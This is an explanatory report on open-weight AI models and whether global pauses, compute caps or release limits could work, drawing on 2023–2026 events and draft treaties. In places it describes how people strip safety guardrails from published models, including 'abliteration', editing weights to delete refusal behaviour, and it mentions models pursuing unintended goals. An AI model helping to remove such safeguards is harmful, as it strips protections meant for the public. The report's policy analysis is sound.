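# Open weights and the feasibility of global limits on AI development

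## What open weights are and what a global limit would restrict

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Companies in several countries, above all China, publish such models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

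In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, the firms that make the most capable models, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development. Others want development to stop entirely, or want a treaty that caps the size of training runs. All of these plans depend on governments being able to find the people they want to restrain, and nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model. People disagree about whether open weights therefore make a global limit unworkable.

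### What a developer publishes

A model consists of its architecture (the plan of the calculation), the code that trains and runs it, its training data and its weights. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a developer can release or withhold each of these separately. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, a company can publish the weights, withhold the data and training code, and still call the result "open". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore avoid the term "open-source" for these releases. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can run and retrain it, which is what matters for a limit on AI development.

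An open-weight release is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder than storing it. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. The files usually come with a licence, but it does little to stop someone willing to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

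Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Customers type into an app or send text from a program through an application programming interface (API), and the answer comes back over the internet. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or switch the model off.

In June 2026, Anthropic had to disable two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told the company on June 12 that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. It could not have done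 this if customers had held copies on their own machines. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats this as a question of ownership: only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, while a company lends out a closed one on its own terms.

### Training, running and copying a model

Developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest run, they feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights whenever it predicts the next word badly. After "The capital of France is", for example, the adjustment makes "Paris" more likely. Post-training is any later training of the model. In fine-tuning, a developer might show it a few thousand well-written replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, a developer might have it attempt mathematics problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers.

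Inference means running the finished model, as when someone asks it for a recipe, and it does not change the weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company could ask a rival's model 100,000 questions and train its own model on the answers.

To compare these activities, and to write a limit on any of them, people count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.4. A common approximation gives the total for a training run:

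training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this purpose, the parameters are the weights, and a token is a word or part of one. To predict a token, the computer performs two operations for each parameter, multiplying by it and adding the result to a running sum. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

If the model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the run needs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is 60 times the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at which the European Union begins to treat a model as "general-purpose", according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

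By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the pre-training compute. Inference skips the correction step and needs only about two operations per parameter per token, so generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. The compute used for pre-training could generate 30 billion such answers.

The approximation has limits. Many recent open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning can also take far more compute than a small round of fine-tuning, because the model has to generate many attempts for each useful training signal. Anyone drafting a rule on training FLOP must decide whether to count the compute used to generate those attempts.

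The European Commission (2025) lists two methods of estimating the total, one based on architecture and one on hardware. The hardware method essentially multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and by the hours they ran. An inspector who knows these figures can estimate the size of a run without seeing the model.

### Five kinds of limit

People often use "pause" or "slowdown" to mean quite different rules. Five are under discussion, and they differ most in what a government or international body would have to control.

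| Limit | What it forbids | What someone has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Some class of AI development, usually large training runs | Chips and training runs; in strict versions, research as well |
| Compute cap | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Large groups of chips and the work they do |
| Pacing | Capability gains above a chosen rate | How developers divide their chips, and how far they let AI do their research |
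| Publication ban | Release of weights above a capability level | Publication |
| Mandatory testing | Release of a model, open or closed, that has not passed | Publication and commercial use, with access to the model beforehand |

Some proposed pauses would restrict much more than training runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporary halt to all improvements in frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies keep for internal use. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of additional AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece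 that opposes the bill.

A compute cap restricts only training that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and draft treaties set that threshold at different levels. Such a cap is easy to state, but FLOP are only a proxy for capability. Algorithmic progress (better methods) keeps reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed cap permits stronger models over time.

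Pacing is the loosest of these terms. Lifland and colleagues use it to mean moderating when AI above some capability level appears, and they include a temporary pause among their options. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses it more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where pacing gives companies enough time to align and safeguard their models while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The narrower sense, slowing without halting, is more useful because it distinguishes pacing from a pause.

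*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides the available methods into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit reduces the resources that go into improving AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies devote at least 70% of their computing to inference for customers and 25% to safety work whose code and outputs they publish, with outside auditors checking the split. A safety gate holds back further development until a model meets a standard. A speed limit caps how much progress is allowed in a given time. Anthropic has adopted a mild speed limit. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

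The last two limits apply when a model is released, not when it is trained. Bateman and colleagues, a group drawn from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed in 2024 that a small subset of models, mostly future ones, might warrant more restricted release. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with tiers of access between fully open and closed. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. It wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the testing would have to be global to be effective. The two limits overlap because a ban above a capability level requires measuring that capability.

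Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei has also written that governments should have the release of a model that falls short "blocked or reversed". Governments can do either with a closed model, but they can only block the release of an open-weight model, not reverse it. The case against global limits starts from this difference.

### The argument and the reply

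The Free Beacon piece argues that advocates of a pause are "already too late" because open-weight hacking tools are in use and no treaty will recall them.

1. **Nobody can withdraw released weights.** Users can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".
2. **Whoever holds the weights can improve them cheaply.** The original developer has already paid for pre-training, so the holder pays only for post-training. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, reports thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed every safety guardrail.
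3. **Outsiders can hardly observe their use.** People run the models on their own or rented machines. No central source has the full picture, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found when they tried to measure the spread of Chinese models; they had to rely on indicators such as download counts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in the summary given by IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, likewise describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.
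4. **One developer's release is enough to defeat everyone else's restraint.** A company may judge a model too dangerous to publish, and another can publish a similar one after minimal evaluation, as Özcan and colleagues observe.
5. **Leading developers therefore lose by stopping.** While they stand still, others build on the published models and catch up or overtake them.
6. **A pause therefore cannot be enforced.** Governments cannot find everyone who is carrying on, and those with leading companies at home have little reason to try.

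The argument depends heavily on what "improve" means in the second premise. Removing a model's refusal to help with hacking makes it more dangerous but not necessarily more capable. The leaders lose by stopping only if people with published weights can improve those models to the level at which the leaders stopped, and eventually beyond it. Astral Codex Ten contends that people with an open-weight model can currently use it but not improve it, and contrasts this with a world in which anyone with such a model could be "their own frontier lab".

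The fourth premise is also ambiguous about when the decisive release happens. It might come before a pause begins, in which case the published model's capabilities are at least known. Or a developer outside the agreement might keep training during the pause and publish a stronger model. That developer would need the chips for a large training run, so the two cases call for different kinds of control.

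The argument also applies more to some of the five limits than to others. It is aimed at pauses and compute caps, and at pacing to the extent that leaders who slow down also lose some of their lead. A ban on publishing weights partly answers it, because unreleased weights do not need to be withdrawn, but the ban cannot affect models that have already been released.

A common reply is that closed models leak anyway. A closed model's weights are also a set of files, and a thief who copies them has exactly what a downloader would have had. Distillation requires no break-in, only enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers. It produces an imitation rather than a copy, and training the imitation still takes chips, but far fewer than training from scratch. In its July statement, Anthropic said distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but not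 equal or surpass them. If that is right, a ban on open weights would mainly burden people who obey it, while determined states and criminals would get the capability in other ways. Supporters of open weights make this point with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", according to Astral Codex Ten.

Lifland and colleagues use the same leaks to argue for slowing down. If Chinese companies distil American models and steal American algorithms, then slower American progress leaves them less to take, and China slows as well. On this view, leakage weakens the case for keeping weights closed, but it also weakens the fifth premise, because followers who depend on the leaders' models cannot continue at full speed once the leaders stop. The two sides differ on the empirical question of how much the followers depend on those models and how much they could do with their own chips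 and researchers.

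## How open releases have shaped the debate over pausing AI since 2023

### The pause letter and the LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, after which anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices, which removed some copies but not others.

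Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released days before. They wanted the pause to cover all key actors and be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The letter did not mention published weights, but in April the institute recommended measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models.

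The leaked LLaMA models were far smaller than those the letter was about. Training the largest took about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (6 FLOP per parameter per token × 65 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens). The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly forty times as much. Laboratories could have fully observed the pause while thousands of other people continued to fine-tune LLaMA.

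Fine-tuning turned out to be very cheap. Ten days after LLaMA leaked, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600. The researchers soon took down their public demo, partly over safety, but they had already published the data and code. In an internal memo that leaked in May, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people tinkering with open models. If so, a pause at the biggest companies would have left AI development to everyone else.

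The prediction was right that an open-weight model would reach GPT-4's level, but this took sixteen months, until Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta pre-trained a new model with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nobody reached that level by fine-tuning the leaked weights at home. A compute cap at GPT-4's level would have prohibited Meta's training run.

No leading laboratory paused in 2023. Musk founded a new laboratory, xAI, that year, and it published the weights of its model Grok-1 in March 2024.

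Other critics argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire even if the laboratories obeyed it. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and progress there would limit how long the pause could last. Chips would also keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. This last worry depends heavily on the length of the pause, since at the same rate the six months in the letter would have added only about 15%.

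No pause took place, so nobody knows whether these effects would have followed. The critics were right that other countries would keep developing AI, a point that mattered later. They said little about open weights, and their case did not depend on them, because a rival state that trains its own models can ignore a pause whether or not anyone publishes anything.

### From the protest at Meta to DeepSeek R1

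Meta responded to the leak by publishing more, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that let most companies use the weights commercially for free. On September 29 a small group of protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco office and accused it of "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, campaigned for a pause. The complaint had shifted from carelessness, which better security might have fixed, to Meta's decision to release the weights deliberately.

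A month later Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a statement that reached the opposite conclusion. Its signatories, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous.

Meta ignored the protest. When Mark Zuckerberg released Llama 3.1 the following summer, he argued that America's adversaries would steal closed models anyway. He was more guarded in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. The protesters' point that released weights cannot be recalled has held up, and nobody has withdrawn Llama 2. But Meta now looks like a less apt target, because by the time Zuckerberg hesitated, the open-weight models that worried US officials came from China.

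DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, changed the debate over pausing AI on January 20, 2025, when it published the weights of R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Its licence let anyone modify the model or train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to fine-tune six smaller models, some built on Meta's Llama.

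Public attention focused on $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. The estimate excluded earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

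People drew different lessons from R1. Many in Washington concluded that the United States could not afford to slow down. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish weights so that the world would build on American models rather than Chinese ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei concluded that export controls on chips mattered more than before.

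The 2023 letter appealed to laboratories, the best known of which were American. R1 showed that a pause among those companies alone would leave a capable developer in China free to train, publish and hire. It did not show that such a developer could do without a large cluster. V3, the model R1 was built on, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 but still far out of reach for someone with a few chips.

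Advocates of a halt responded by asking for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that such a system could be built safely and controllably. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no six-month limit and did not use a named model as a threshold. Its single sentence does not address open weights or who would check the training runs of a developer that did not sign.

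### Kimi K3 and the quarrel of July 2026

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Axios added that the model had been available for only hours and that early results might overstate its performance. It cost about $12 per million tokens, which was more than Moonshot's earlier models and close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range ones.

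Moonshot promised to release K3's weights on July 27, and for more than a week the model was called open-weight although its weights were not yet available. Politicians in Washington reacted before the release. They were alarmed that a Chinese company had come so close to the frontier, and it would have been just as close with a closed model.

K3 is also much larger than LLaMA. At two bytes per weight, its files take up 5.6 terabytes, and just holding them in memory requires 70 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can reduce that number several-fold, but mostly companies, universities and governments can run K3 on their own machines, whereas hobbyists ran the smaller LLaMA models on laptops.

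Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models. The White House accused one of them, Moonshot, of large-scale theft. Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A year earlier, the administration had promoted open weights as a way to spread American technology.

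Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies answered with an open letter warning against "premature restrictions". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it in his first post on X, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google and OpenAI added their names later, over the weekend of July 25, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control over the models they use. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access to a capability helps defenders more than attackers. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation. Several of them stood to gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips for running such models, and Microsoft rents out computers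 to run them on. Their arguments may still be right, but the letter is poor evidence of what the companies would say about a model that threatened their own business.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American labs would hardly lobby against open weights unless they saw them as serious competition.

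In Anthropic's statement of July 27, Amodei replied by rejecting a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. The first is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it for military dominance or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights hardly affects this danger, and he suggested that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. The second is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Amodei granted that open weights may well carry a higher risk here, but argued that banning their use by American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

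He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Governments should make safety testing mandatory before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter but disputed both of its claims about safety. He argued, for example, that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wanted testing to decide the matter. Pre-release tests can measure what a model can do, but they are less suited to finding out whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, since that also depends on how fast hospitals, vaccine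 makers and software companies react.

Anthropic also has commercial interests in this. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both slow its Chinese competitors, though a ban, which Amodei rejected, would have protected it more directly.

The July dispute was about who may publish and use finished models, not about a pause. Amodei's first two measures apply to chips and to access to closed models, not to published files. His third, testing, would apply to publication, but it would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this possible because China also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons. A global testing rule faces much the same difficulty as a global pause, because a single capable developer who did not take part could defeat either one.

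### The slowdown proposals and official texts of autumn 2026

By September the debate had shifted from publishing models to how fast they were being built. Amodei called for pacing AI development in an essay that autumn, and he was not the only executive to express concern publicly about losing control. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert judged that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further than the executives and asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international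 agreement to slow AI down.

Governments have since produced several texts, all of them much milder than that.

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and with encouraging further cooperation. A hotline would not limit the training or publication of models, but it could still be useful for open weights, because an incident involving one country's published model may well happen in the other.

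On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

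The accord is voluntary and does not slow AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open whether the measures should one day become law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

None of the four layers deals with the release of weights. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the first requires companies to monitor their models "during training and deployment". A company can monitor a model in deployment only if it hosts the model, so for an open-weight model the promised controls end, in practice, on the day of release. Meta and Nvidia, which have published weights, signed without having to say how they would handle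 this gap.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on November 9, is more explicit. In the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models acknowledge the risk that people remove or get around safeguards, "including abliteration". Abliteration means finding the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to delete it. The developers also acknowledge the importance of addressing the risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety.

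That wording doesn't commit anyone to a specific action. In a more substantive clause, the developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Because the promise is limited to operations the developers control, it does not cover published weights.

Hugging Face and Mistral AI, a French company known for publishing weights, signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek signed, so the clause on open weights does not bind the companies whose releases had caused the most alarm.

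The text was still changing after the signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch copy, from a day later, lists nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results. Any limit on training would need verification, but the signatories did not say what they wanted to verify.

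Britain is aiming for a wider group. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The article also includes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

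Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of them is the publication of weights, a pause or a compute cap. But the G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which the Paris Call won over. If its members agreed to independent checks of both open and closed models before release, they would have something close to the global testing rule that Amodei asked for in July.

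## What draft treaties and campaign plans say about releasing weights

The stricter proposals come from research groups and campaigners, not governments. Most focus on training and give little attention to publishing weights. Those that address it disagree. The most detailed draft treaty would leave published weights in circulation but ban much AI research, while a rival plan would make the research public and ban advanced open-weight models.

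### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The proposed halt to superintelligence development could last decades. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and could adjust the agreement's numerical thresholds, but either country could veto its changes.

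The draft sets three thresholds:

- Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance and submit its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nobody may post-train an existing model.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

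Smaller runs need no permission.

The definition of post-training matters most for open weights. Any further training of a model created before the agreement counts as post-training, however extensive. Without this rule, a developer could download DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train according to Scher and colleagues, and use almost 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP more to improve it. The rule would limit the developer to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 2.5% of the original compute.

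Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these limits. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example, at 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, would have to be more than 1,600 times larger before anyone had to report it. The agreement therefore would not stop people from removing the safeguards from a published model, which takes little compute. It is meant to stop them from making the model much more capable, though 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP may or may not be a low enough limit for that.

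Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Several are open-weight, including R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. In their commentary on the training limits, the drafters concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they consider it feasible to prevent large modifications. The limits would ban training such models again, but people could keep using the existing ones.

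The concession rests on a judgement about how dangerous those models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI systems as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they added, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures than their draft contains. Developers have since published stronger models, including Kimi K3. Any model published before an agreement took effect would already be in circulation, so the concession becomes less safe the longer governments wait.

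### Chips and research under the agreement

The agreement would put some use of published weights under observation, but it would not ban their use. Governments would have to place every covered chip cluster in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they sit in one place, work on a task together or have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

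Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The drafters set the threshold at 16 H100s so that hobbyists would rarely own a covered cluster and training a forbidden model on an undeclared cluster would take a long time.

The memory limit also affects who can run a large open-weight model in private. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes. R1 fits, since it has 671 billion weights, which DeepSeek published mostly at one byte each. Kimi K3 is too large, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A company could keep using K3, but only on chips that inspectors monitor.

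*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same definition but counts only computing capacity. Under that wording, someone with slower chips and plenty of memory could run a very large model without declaring anything. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent illicit training across many small clusters, but counting memory also restricts undeclared inference.

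Limits on FLOP would weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what used to take about 240 times as much. They therefore propose restricting research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered machines, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

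The draft agreement forbids countries from sharing prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with reports explaining how it had trained them. Under the agreement, a developer with a new and more efficient training method could not publish such a report.

### The missing rule on new releases

No article of the agreement stops a developer from publishing the weights of a model it was allowed to train. Inspectors can withhold approval of a training run. The Technical Body can order a pause if its monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and it can test the finished model. But those tests are meant to determine whether the thresholds need changing, not to clear the model for release. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, lists no rule on publication either.

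The omission may not matter much for small new models, since the drafters consider models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP harmless so far. It matters more for closed models that already exist. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as of 2025. The owner of one could publish its weights the day after the agreement took effect without breaking any specific limit. Anyone with enough chips could then run the model, and the agreement would newly restrict only heavy post-training of it.

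A government could argue that such a release breaks Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. That would be a weak basis for punishing a company, because the draft otherwise spells out its prohibitions in detail. One more article banning the publication of any model above the training threshold would close the gap.

The drafters suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing, with biological weapons as their example. They list this among the preparatory steps that governments could take today, but they did not include it in the treaty's articles.

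Enforcement therefore depends on chips and people. The agreement allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, protects whistleblowers and provides for interviews with researchers. If a state keeps violating the agreement, other countries could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. It is uncertain how reliably inspectors could find undeclared clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

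### Other treaties and campaign plans

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil had proposed a simpler treaty in 2023. It would ban the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of compute. Governments would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. The treaty's main provisions do not cover the publication of weights. The ban would prevent new open-weight models above the threshold but would not affect existing ones.

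Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could cross a compute threshold if they accepted strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the company's governance and its information security, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. There is little point in auditing how well a company protects its weights from theft if it is about to publish them, so oversight of open-weight developers would have to rely mostly on auditing the model itself.

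ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, partly by requiring licences for large training runs. A licence could include conditions on publishing weights, which makes it more adaptable than a cap alone. PauseAI, an international protest group, wants a treaty that halts the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their developers can guarantee safety. The treaty would also allow deployment only after tests find no dangerous capabilities. This rule would cover open-weight releases, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model.

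In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists by securing chips and weights, much as governments guard fissile material. Their strategy does not rely on a pause, and their argument against publishing the most dangerous models would hold even if no country slowed down.

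*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, is a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule as roughly that anyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run, including fine-tuning experiments.

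Plan A would ban any further advanced open-weight models, according to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders would get the methods and the chance to experiment, but not the weights.

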